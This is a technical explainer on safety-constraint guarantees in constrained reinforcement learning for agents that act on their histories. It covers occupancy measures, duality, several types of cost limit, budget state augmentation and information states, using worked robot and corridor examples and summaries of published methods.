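# Safety-constraint guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies that act on their history

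## Constraints, costs and policies with memory

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. A delivery robot might earn reward for arriving quickly and incur cost for driving through areas where people work. A language model might earn reward for helpful answers while a constraint keeps harmful ones rare.

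Most mathematical guarantees in this field assume that the agent sees the complete state of its surroundings. A robot with imperfect sensors cannot see all of it, and a language model chooses each word based on the text so far. Such agents act on a history, which is everything the agent has observed and done in the current episode (one run of the task from start to finish), or on a summary of that history.

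### Reward, cost and a limit

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that follows. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the Markov property as an equation: given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the earlier history. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every time step.

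Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, and the value of a policy is the expected total:

V_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Starting the sum from state s gives V(s), and also fixing the first action a gives Q(s, a). The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much the agent gains by taking action a now instead of letting the policy choose.

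A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to a Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as maximising V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d, where V_c(π) is the expected cost return. The cost return is the discounted total cost of one episode. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

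*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example of a robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot starts at the middle of the left edge and earns 1 per step once it reaches a goal on the opposite side. Every step in an unsafe cell costs 1. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves in one of the four directions at random.

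With γ = 0.9, a robot that stayed in an unsafe cell forever would have a cost return of 10. The limit in the experiment is 0.692. If every episode contained exactly one unsafe step, the policy would break the limit if that step were step 3, which adds 0.9³ = 0.729, but comply if it were step 4, which adds 0.656. Discounting therefore gives later harm less weight. The limit also applies to the average over episodes, so single episodes can exceed it.

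### When the agent cannot see the state

The robot in this example does not know which cell it occupies. Its sensor reports one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal), and one time in ten it picks the label at random. Many cells share a label even when the sensor works. Adding observations of this kind to a CMDP, and hiding the state behind them, produces a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). The history at step t is then

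h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where o stands for an observation. Histories multiply quickly. With five labels and four actions there are 2,000 possible histories after two steps and 800,000 after four.

The classical remedy is to compress the history into a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief b to

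b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each cell after the robot's move, based on the old belief. The factor O(o | s′), the probability of observing o in state s′, then raises the weight of cells that fit the new reading. For maximising expected reward, the belief is as good as the full history. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) note that the belief is hard to use because the update is computationally heavy and requires exact knowledge of P and O, which an agent that learns from experience lacks.

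Learned agents therefore use less computationally demanding kinds of memory, or no memory. A memoryless policy chooses its action from only the current observation. A window policy uses a fixed number of recent observations and actions. A recurrent policy keeps a vector that a neural network updates at every step from its previous value and the new observation, and it computes the action from that vector. A transformer policy keeps the recent past itself, as a sequence of tokens, and computes each action from the whole sequence. Because the sequence has a maximum length, a transformer policy is technically a window policy with a very long window.

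Researchers call the recurrent vector a "hidden state", which is easy to confuse with the hidden state of the environment. Ordinary training does not ensure that the vector approximates the belief, although that is the standard interpretation, set out in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026). Wang and colleagues gave agents a recurrent network with fixed random weights and trained only the layers around it. These agents still recalled information over hundreds of steps and performed about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, so a memory vector can be useful without being trained to track hidden states.

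The best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the history, a result that *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites from earlier work. In that paper's experiments, however, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one in 60% of the test problems. According to the survey in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practitioners mostly use recurrent networks and transformers, while theorists have concentrated on simpler mechanisms such as fixed windows. A guarantee for window policies therefore does not automatically apply to the agents that people deploy.

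### Putting a price on cost

Most methods for constrained problems fold the constraint into the objective. They maximise the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d)

over policies, where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier acts as a price: each unit of expected cost above the limit takes λ units off the score, and each unit below the limit adds λ. For a fixed λ the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which existing algorithms can handle.

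The right weight λ is hard to find. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that a designer who sets such weights by hand has no simple way to tell what cost the finished policy will incur. Primal–dual training instead adjusts λ automatically, alternating between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. The update raises λ if the policy's expected cost exceeds d and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under d.

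Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, test algorithms on a one-step problem with two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. The best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability p = 0.3. The Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.3), where λ is the multiplier on the constraint. When λ is below 1, always taking the risky action maximizes the Lagrangian, and when λ is above 1, never taking it does. At λ = 1 every p gives 0.3, so the correct multiplier gives the optimal value but does not determine the optimal policy.

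The example also shows that constrained problems generally need randomised policies. An unconstrained MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but of the two deterministic policies here, one breaks the limit and the other earns no reward.

### Why the current state is enough, and when it stops being enough

In a CMDP whose state the agent can see, memory brings no benefit. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* contains a proof for discounted problems with countably many states. Much of constrained reinforcement learning relies on this fact, including the work of Achiam and colleagues, who search only among stationary policies.

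Take any policy, even one that consults the entire past. Let μ(s, a) be its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a there, scaled so that the frequencies sum to 1. This table of frequencies fixes both expected totals, since

V_r(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

and the same holds for cost. Now define a stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/μ(s), where μ(s) is the total frequency of state s. The original policy's frequencies obey a balance equation,

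μ(s) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

in which ρ is the distribution of starting states and the sum runs over all preceding states and actions. The stationary policy's frequencies obey the same equation with the same proportions of actions, and because γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution. The two policies thus share an occupancy measure, and with it their expected reward and expected cost. Whatever the elaborate policy achieves within the limit, the stationary one achieves too.

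The argument requires the current state and action to determine the probabilities of the next state, as well as the reward and cost. Both conditions fail when the robot's sensor label replaces its cell as the state. A "near-hazard" reading after two moves to the right may come from a different cell than the same reading after two moves up, so the frequency of each label-action pair no longer determines which label follows or how much cost accrues. A memoryless policy that copies those frequencies can visit different cells from the policy it imitates, and can break a limit that the original kept.

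Sinha and Mahajan give two examples, neither with a constraint, of how much reward a policy can lose by ignoring its history. In the first, an agent moves along a line of cells and sees only which of two colours its cell has. One action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The two actions swap effects at ever wider intervals along the line. An agent that counts its steps always knows where it is and collects a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9. The best fixed rule from colour to action collects about 4.0 by their formula, and randomising the rule hardly helps. In the second example, the agent observes nothing, and the best unchanging policy picks one of its two actions with probability about 0.39, so randomising does improve on always taking the same action.

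Sinha and Mahajan also show that an agent with complete recall and no constraint does not need such randomness. Their argument depends on the absence of a constraint. In the constrained two-action problem above, the best policy randomises even though nothing is hidden from the agent. A policy for a CPOMDP may need both memory and randomness.

Memory can make the argument valid again because the full history is a Markov state, as Zaccaria and colleagues show for CPOMDPs. More generally, *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that enlarging the state turns any policy with finite memory into a memoryless one.

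### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

A claim that some method "guarantees the constraint" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest safety guarantee is that using a multiplier does not change the optimum. For each λ, some value is the highest Lagrangian that any policy attains. The smallest of these values across all λ is never below the best reward available within the limit, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for policies that see a Markov state if rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly below the limit. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) contains a counterpart for policies that use the history. The theorem compares two optimal values and does not cover the policy that a training run delivers. In the two-action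 problem the gap is zero, but at λ = 1 the policy that always takes the risky action also maximises the Lagrangian, at more than three times the permitted cost.

Under a guarantee on the average, the mean expected cost of the policies π_0, …, π_{K−1} produced during training exceeds d by at most an error that shrinks as K grows. Standard analyses of primal–dual training prove this kind of guarantee. A run on the two-action problem that spent three updates in ten at "always risky" and the rest at "never risky" would satisfy it. Lu and colleagues observed similar oscillation in a standard primal–dual method. To deploy what the theorem covers, an operator would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random, and that policy might violate the limit badly. Lu and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own method, bounding the violation of the final policy in CMDPs with an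 observable state. The guarantee of Zaccaria and colleagues covers hidden states but holds only for the average.

Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, gives a per-update bound on expected cost. It restricts how far each update may move the action probabilities, which guarantees that the new policy's expected cost is at most the limit d plus an amount that grows with the permitted step size. The bound therefore allows some violation, and it becomes less useful as that extra amount grows.

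The most demanding guarantee is that every policy run during training meets the limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this safe exploration. Their definition includes the slightly altered policies that some algorithms run only to estimate how to improve the current one. They prove that their method achieves safe exploration with high probability, given a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. In their experiments, the primal–dual baseline repeatedly exceeded the limit but came closer to the best attainable reward than their method did. The guarantee covers expected cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still produce a high-cost episode.

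Chen and colleagues study language models, whose states are prompts and dialogue histories. A model's vocabulary and context window are finite, so the set of these states is also finite, and CMDP theory applies in principle. This argument does not extend to a robot with noisy sensors and a short memory, because its memory omits part of what determines the next observation and cost. The open question in certifying a policy with memory is which of the four guarantees still hold when it acts on histories, and what extra assumptions, data or loss of reward each then requires.

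## Stating what the constraint promises

All the guarantees so far concern the expected cost return. This expected value can stay under its limit even if a policy acts unsafely on some histories, and a policy with memory can distinguish more histories than a memoryless one. How much safety a guarantee provides therefore depends on the form of the constraint, as does the amount of memory a policy needs.

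### A limit that a policy keeps while failing every time

Suppose a delivery robot's first sensor reading shows, in one episode out of ten, that people are working in the corridor ahead. The robot takes the corridor anyway and incurs a cost of 1. A detour would incur no cost but would earn less reward. In the other nine episodes, the corridor is empty and taking it incurs no cost. The expected cost return is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the robot complies with a limit of 0.1, even though it incurs the cost whenever its history begins with the warning. This policy is optimal under the limit because the corridor always earns more reward than the detour.

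The arithmetic is general. If a policy reaches some history with probability p, and its other episodes cost m on average, an overall limit d leaves room for an expected cost of

(d − (1 − p)m) / p

in the episodes that pass through that history. For the robot this is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the warning came in one episode out of a thousand, the same limit would permit a cost of 100 each time. An average limit is loosest on the rarest histories.

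Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, derive this leftover limit for long-run averages and illustrate it with a lottery. A player may be broke at most 30% of the time, averaged over winning and losing. A loser who lives prudently is broke 20% of the time. With a 1% chance of winning, the leftover limit for winners is 1,020% of the time, so it does not constrain them, and the optimal policy squanders the prize.

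A limit on the overall average can also make the agent too cautious. In an example that Chong and colleagues take from earlier work by Haviv, the process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent chooses between two regions, and the one with the higher reward has bad states 10% of the time. The limit is 12.5%. The higher-reward region meets the limit by itself, but choosing it would bring the overall average to 15%. The agent must therefore choose the lower-reward region to offset bad states in a region it did not enter. The agent sees the full state in both examples, so hidden information causes neither problem.

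### Four forms of limit

If C is the cost return of a single episode, the basic constraint is E[C] ≤ d. Three other forms are common. A probability limit, or chance constraint, requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, where ℓ is the budget for one episode and ε is the tolerated share of episodes that exceed it. An every-episode limit requires C ≤ ℓ with probability 1 ("almost surely"). A limit at every history requires that, after each history the policy can reach, the cost so far plus the expected future cost is at most d.

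| Form of limit | Applied to the corridor robot | Does the robot comply? | What a policy may have to track besides the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 0.1 | Yes, the average is 0.1 | Nothing |
| Probability | P(C > 0.5) ≤ 0.1 | Yes, the probability is 0.1 | Cost so far |
| Every episode | C ≤ 0.5 always | No, one episode in ten costs 1 | Cost so far |
| Every history | Expected total ≤ 0.1 after any history | No, it is 1 after the warning | Expected cost charged so far |

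The robot's policy also satisfies the probability limit, which caps the number of bad episodes but lets the agent choose which ones they are. A stricter constraint, taken from finance, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. The robot's worst tenth of episodes cost 1 on average, so its policy violates a CVaR limit of 0.5 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the worst fifth cost 0.5 on average, and the policy satisfies the limit.

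Stricter forms of the constraint can be impossible to satisfy. In Haviv's example, no policy keeps bad states below 12.5% in every run, because half the runs end in the region where bad states take up 20%. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect, which here means the two regions it can choose between.

### Why an every-episode budget needs the cost so far

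In a fully observed problem, a policy needs only the current state to handle a limit on expected cost, because policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost. Their costs can still be distributed differently. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a robot into a hazard half the time, at a cost of 1, and the robot reaches the same fork either way. At the fork, a shortcut earns 1 and costs 1, while the long way earns nothing and costs nothing. The budget is 1, and there is no discounting.

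A robot that remembers whether a gust hit it takes the shortcut only if none did. Its cost is exactly 1 in every episode, and its average reward is 0.5. A memoryless policy with the same frequencies takes the shortcut at random half the time. Its expected reward and cost are the same, but in a quarter of episodes its cost is 2, which exceeds the budget. The only memoryless policy that always stays within the budget never takes the shortcut, so its reward is 0.

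Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this problem by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z_0 = ℓ and follows the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to match the next step, where each cost counts for less. Because costs are never negative, the agent can't regain budget it has used, so an episode stays within ℓ exactly when z is at least 0 at every step. The method then drops the constraint and changes the objective so that the agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0 and a penalty n at every step after z turns negative. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on the modified problem.

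Sootla and colleagues prove two results about this construction. The first assumes a compact set of actions, bounded and lower semicontinuous task costs (negative rewards), and transition probabilities that vary continuously with state and action. Under these assumptions, for any finite n, some optimal policy depends only on the state and z, and as n grows the optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty. The second result is that, under the infinite penalty, if an optimal policy exists and its expected task cost is finite, it stays within the budget almost surely, because any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

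"Almost surely safe" thus describes the exact solution of a problem with an infinite penalty, provided that some policy can stay within the budget at all. Training finds an approximate solution using a finite penalty, n. With a finite penalty, a policy can gain by risking a budget violation whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. Designers cannot fix this simply by choosing a very large n. On a double-pendulum task, raising n to 100 reduced the number of outlying high-cost episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems.

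In experiments, the augmented agents usually stayed within budget. On a pendulum swing-up task, with five training runs per algorithm and 100 test episodes for each, they did so in every episode, while multiplier methods and constrained policy optimization exceeded the budget in some. On the double pendulum, these two methods kept the average cost within budget, but their costs were high from some starting positions and low from others, much like the corridor robot's. In Safety Gym, a more complicated navigation benchmark, the augmented agents also exceeded the budget in a few episodes.

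Sootla and colleagues then removed z from the state but kept the penalty. The double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at its task. Removing z did little harm on the swing-up task, because its episodes start alike and have similar budgets left at any given time. A test on such a task can easily fail to show the need for memory. The method does not prevent violations during training. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, addresses that problem with the same added variable.

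A policy with memory needs z as a separate input unless its memory retains the costs incurred so far. A full history with observed costs determines z, but a window policy loses every cost older than its window. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general rule that if past events determine which choices remain open, the state must include a record of them. An agent that never observes its costs cannot compute z and has to work with expected costs instead.

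### Budgets during text generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to language models. The state consists of the prompt, the tokens generated so far and the remaining budget, and each new token is an action. A cost model scores the response for harmfulness as it is generated, and a reward model scores the finished response for helpfulness.

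Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples many continuations in blocks of 32 tokens and continues from the ones with the best scores. A continuation receives a large penalty if it has used up the budget, or if a small trained network, the critic, predicts that it will. The critic takes the language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. Ji and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if the activations determine the same costs and transitions as the text does. Their safety theorem has the same core condition as the earlier one, that an optimal policy with finite cost exists under the infinite penalty.

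They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard set of prompts for safety research, with a budget of 10. With Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, compared with 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. The theorem's optimal policy would stay within the budget almost surely, but the search only approximates that policy. It chooses from a finite sample, and if it finds no acceptable candidate within a fixed number of attempts (two in the experiments), it continues with the last batch anyway.

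The same cost model steered the search and graded the responses, so a harmful answer that this model scores as harmless counts as safe in the 100% figure. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) to future work.

### A limit at every history

When the state is hidden, requiring every episode to stay within a budget may be too strict, because often no policy can rule out an unlucky episode exceeding it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a constraint between the average and the worst case.

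Their example is a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but may contain rocks that would damage the rover's wheels, at a cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 5. In a simplified version, the rover sets out for tunnel A and then receives a reading of the terrain. Half the time the reading indicates likely rocks, and going on has an expected cost of 8. Otherwise the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, so always going on meets the limit, and it is optimal, with an expected reward of 12. But after a bad reading, the rover accepts an expected cost of 8 even though another action would keep it within 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

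Replanning does not solve the problem. A rover that recalculates after the bad reading turns away from tunnel A, but by then it has already taken a route that was attractive only if it continued. In the experiments, replanning at every step cut the average reward on this task from 12.00 to 6.12, while a plan that used tunnel B from the start had a reward of 10.00.

The recursive constraint requires, after every history h_t that the policy can reach,

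W(h_t) + γ^t V_c(h_t) ≤ d

where V_c(h_t) is the expected future cost and W(h_t) is the discounted cost charged so far. The charge for each action is its expected cost, given what the history showed when the agent took it. An equivalent rule gives the agent an allowance for future cost. The allowance starts at d and, after an action with expected cost C(b_t, a_t) under the current belief, becomes

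d(h_{t+1}) = (d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ

This is the update for z with expected cost in place of actual cost. The belief and the allowance together form a Markov state.

Under this constraint, the rover may not continue after the bad reading, and the corridor robot must take its detour. The limit is no longer looser for rare histories. The cost of a single episode can still exceed d. For example, a rover whose belief assigns equal probability to rocks and clear ground may enter the tunnel at an expected cost of 5 and then incur a cost of 10.

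The recursive constraint also makes randomisation unnecessary. Under a single overall limit, an optimal policy may choose at random between an action that breaks the limit and one that stays well below it. With a limit at every history, the chosen action becomes part of the history, so each action must comply on its own. The agent can then always take the one with the higher reward. Ho and colleagues prove that if at least one policy satisfies the constraint at every history, some optimal policy is deterministic.

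Ho and colleagues' planner, which requires a known model of the environment, produced no violations on six test problems. A standard planner for the overall limit let the charged cost exceed the limit in 36% to 75% of trials. Reward fell from 11.98 to 11.77 on one version of a rock-sampling task and from 10.78 to 6.61 on a larger version. The constraint may not explain all of the larger loss. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, their planner still fell well behind on one of the larger problems after 1,000 seconds of computation.

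### Bounding the tail with a mean and a variance

A designer who can tolerate a few bad episodes may prefer a probability limit, but small probabilities are hard to estimate. If 2% of episodes exceed the budget, a batch of 1,000 contains only about 20 that show how to avoid doing so. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the probability with a condition on the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost return. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with finite variance and a mean below ℓ:

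P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For ε = 0.02, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the budget. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for all distributions. For the corridor robot, with μ = 0.1, σ² = 0.09 and ℓ = 1, the bound is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.81) = 0.1, which equals the probability of a cost of 1. With ℓ = 0.5 the bound is 0.36, although the true probability is still 0.1.

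Computing the variance again requires the cost so far. Adding a new cost c to a running total y increases the square of the total by 2yc + c², which depends on y as well as on the current step. Tangri and Calliess therefore add the running total and the current power of the discount factor to the state.

Their algorithm, Canary, extends constrained policy optimization. Let B(π) = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)², which must not exceed 0. If an update solves the algorithm's approximate problem, the new policy satisfies

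B(π_new) ≤ K [ (1/ε − 1)α₂ + 2|ℓ|α₁ + (2α₁/ε)(|μ| + α₁/(1 − γ)) ], with K = √(2δ) γ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the permitted size of the update, γ is the discount factor for costs, and μ is the old policy's expected cost. α₁ and α₂ are the largest absolute values, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured in cost and in squared cost respectively. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K is about 1,400, and a small ε enlarges the bound further. The experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which make K infinite and the bound uninformative.

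The evidence for Canary is therefore empirical. Tangri and Calliess ran it 30 times on each of three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02. Over the second half of training, the average probability of exceeding the budget was 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, and the share of runs that stayed under the threshold was 100%, 87% and 87%. For a CVaR-based method, those shares were 0%, 87% and 53%, but it earned more reward on all three tasks. On two of the tasks, every Canary run settled on a policy that violated the Cantelli condition. Most of those policies still met the probability limit, because the condition is much stricter, but Cantelli's inequality does not guarantee that they do.

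Assuming a normal distribution would give a less strict but dangerous condition. With the trained policies' means and variances, a normal distribution would put the probability of exceeding the budget on the first task at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

Canary's statistical advantage also depends on costs being common, because only episodes with some cost inform its estimates. The corridor robot incurs a cost in exactly the episodes that go wrong, so estimating the variance is no easier than counting violations. The same would hold for a language model that rarely incurs any cost.

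Some constraints, such as how close a car may come to a pedestrian, limit the cost of the worst single step instead of the total cost. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the highest cost so far to the state, then limits the mean of each episode's highest cost plus k times the variance of that cost. An episode's highest cost stays below this sum with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. A designer will rarely know ψ, and the guarantee is weak when ψ is small. With k = 10 and ψ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is only 50%.

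## Treating the history as the state

If the agent sees the state, a remaining budget or a running total of costs can be added to it. If the state is hidden, the history can serve as the state. It contains everything the agent could base a decision on, so a CPOMDP becomes a CMDP whose states are histories, and theorems about CMDPs apply to it. But histories grow at every step, so a practical agent has to compress them, which can lose information relevant to cost even if it keeps everything relevant to reward.

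### Building a CMDP from histories

Zaccaria and colleagues construct the history-state CMDP from the parts of a CPOMDP. A small example shows each part. A robot stands at the door of a corridor. In one episode out of five, people are inside and stay there. The robot's sensor reads "warning" or "clear" and is right four times out of five. The robot can wait for another reading, or end the episode by entering or taking a detour. Entering always gives a reward of 1, and it also incurs a cost of 1 if people are inside.

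The states are the histories of every length. An episode starts in a history that consists of a single observation, which has probability

ρ_H(o) = Σ_s ρ(s) O(o | s)

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The robot's first reading is a warning with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Each history h also determines a belief b_h. After one warning, the probability that people are inside is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

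An action a moves the process to a longer history, with a and the next observation o appended to h. Only o is random, and its probability is

Pr(o | h, a) = Σ_s Σ_s′ b_h(s) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′)

If the robot waits after a first warning, the second reading is a warning with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Reward and cost are expected values under the belief:

r_H(h, a) = Σ_s b_h(s) r(s, a)  and  c_H(h, a) = Σ_s b_h(s) c(s, a)

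Entering therefore has a cost of 0.5 after one warning, 0.8 after two, and 0.2 after a warning followed by a clear reading. The discount factor and the limit d do not change.

### Why expected reward and cost stay the same

Any policy that acts on histories produces the same distribution of histories in both models, by induction on the number of steps. The first observation has the same distribution in each model. If the distribution of histories up to step t is the same, so is the distribution up to step t + 1, because the policy uses the same action probabilities and the next observation has probability Pr(o | h, a) in both models.

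The expected cost at step t is the average of c(s_t, a_t) over hidden states and histories. Averaging over the hidden states first gives c_H(h_t, a_t), because the policy depends only on h_t and so the action is independent of the hidden state given h_t. The same argument applies to the reward. Summing over steps therefore gives each policy the same V_r and V_c in both models, so the same policies satisfy the limit and the same ones are optimal.

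The history-state CMDP matches the real process only in expected totals, so it suits only limits on expected cost. For example, a robot that enters after one warning has a cost of exactly 0.5 in the history-state CMDP, while its real cost is 0 or 1. The robot would seem to satisfy a limit of 0.5 on the cost of every episode, but it would exceed that limit half the time.

With finitely many observations and actions, the set of histories is countable, and so is the state space. Zaccaria and colleagues use standard results for discounted CMDPs with countable state spaces, finitely many actions, and bounded rewards and costs to conclude that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the limit. Treating the history as the state also makes the problem fully observed, so strong duality can be applied to it.

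The theorem that stationary policies suffice also applies, but trivially, because the length of a history identifies the current step and so every policy on histories already counts as stationary. In *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018) describe treating the history as the state as enriching the observation, and say the issue comes down to "What a Markovian policy is Markovian with respect to". They warn that the resulting process may be non-stationary. In Zaccaria and colleagues' version, one transition rule covers histories of every length, but the process still enters a new set of states at each step.

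The argument also holds without a hidden state. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) lets each observation and reward depend in any way on all earlier actions and on random disturbances, and the history still serves as a state. The text that a language model has read and written so far is a history in this sense.

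### What it costs to remember everything

With |O| observations and |A| actions, there are |O|^(t+1) |A|^t possible histories at step t. The grid robot has about 51 trillion at step 10, and a million episodes reach at most a million of them, or one in 51 million. At γ = 0.9, steps from 10 onward still carry about 35% of the total weight in the cost return. Sampling also favours likely histories, so training mostly misses the rare ones, which a limit on average cost constrains least.

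Every step makes the history longer, so an agent sees each history at most once per episode. A learner that stores a separate value for each history also can't use what it learns about one history for any other. Some convergence proofs don't apply for this reason. For example, Sinha and Mahajan's proof for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q(s, a) from experience, assumes that the agent keeps returning to every combination of memory content and action.

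Computing a good policy is hard even without the sampling problem. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues cite proofs that finding the best history-dependent policy can be undecidable when episodes have no end, so no algorithm solves every case. With a fixed number of steps, it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Zaccaria and colleagues add that learning a near-optimal policy takes exponentially many samples in the worst case when the model is unknown. Using a fixed window of recent steps as the state makes the number of states finite but introduces an error in both reward and cost.

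### The belief as an equivalent state

In the formulas above, the history affects reward, cost, the next observation and the next belief only through b_h, so two histories with the same belief have the same prospects for both reward and cost. In the corridor, "warning, wait, clear" and "clear, wait, warning" both lead to a probability of 0.2 that people are inside, so the robot loses nothing by treating them alike.

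The belief has a fixed size, but it varies continuously. For the grid robot, it consists of 49 probabilities that sum to 1, so it is a point in a 48-dimensional space. Subramanian and colleagues note that the worst-case time for exact planning is exponential in the number of hidden states. Theorems that assume a countable state space also do not cover a continuous one. This is less serious with one agent and a fixed starting distribution, because each history produces one belief, so only countably many beliefs can occur.

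Some problems have a simpler state. In the corridor, each warning multiplies the odds that people are inside by 4, and each clear reading divides them by 4. A counter that goes up by 1 for a warning and down by 1 for a clear reading therefore holds the same information as the belief. The robot can update the counter without knowing any probabilities, although someone had to know the problem's structure to see that a counter is enough.

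### When a memory vector is a state

A recurrent network also compresses the history. Its vector z follows a rule of the form

z_{t+1} = φ(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)

Whether z can replace the history depends on what it predicts. Subramanian and colleagues call z an information state if it meets two conditions:

1. Given h_t and a_t, the expected reward depends on h_t only through z_t.
2. Given h_t and a_t, the probabilities of z_{t+1} depend on h_t only through z_t.

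Under these conditions, the best policy on z provably has the same expected return as the best policy on the full history. If z follows the update rule above and is enough to predict the next observation, it meets the second condition. The full history, the belief and the corridor counter all meet these conditions.

A constrained problem needs a third condition, that the expected cost also depends on h_t only through z_t. When all three conditions hold, z is a Markov state with its own reward and cost. The occupancy-measure argument then applies to z, so every policy on histories has a counterpart on z with the same expected reward and cost.

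Ordinary training does not enforce any of these conditions. When they fail, as Sinha and Mahajan explain, standard results about Markov decision processes do not apply directly. One important consequence for safety is that a cost estimate that was correct at z before a policy update can be wrong after it. If several histories lead to the same z, the cost measured there is an average over them, weighted by how often the current policy produces each, and the update changes those weights. The policy's overall expected cost is still well defined, because the hidden state and z together form a Markov process, and an operator can estimate that cost by running the policy.

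### A memory trained on reward alone

In a variant of the corridor example, the sensor is always right and people are inside in half the episodes. The robot reads the sensor at the door and chooses one step later whether to enter or take the detour, at a fork that looks the same every time. Two histories lead to the fork, one with a warning and one without. Entering always gives a reward of 1, and its cost is 1 if there was a warning and 0 otherwise. The detour has zero reward and zero cost.

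Predicting reward doesn't require the sensor reading, so a network trained to do it may discard the reading. Suppose the network produces the same vector at the fork after both histories. That vector meets both conditions for an information state, and the robot loses nothing by using it when there is no constraint. Under a constraint, the robot does much worse than it could with the reading, because it must enter with the same probability p after both histories. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 0.5p.

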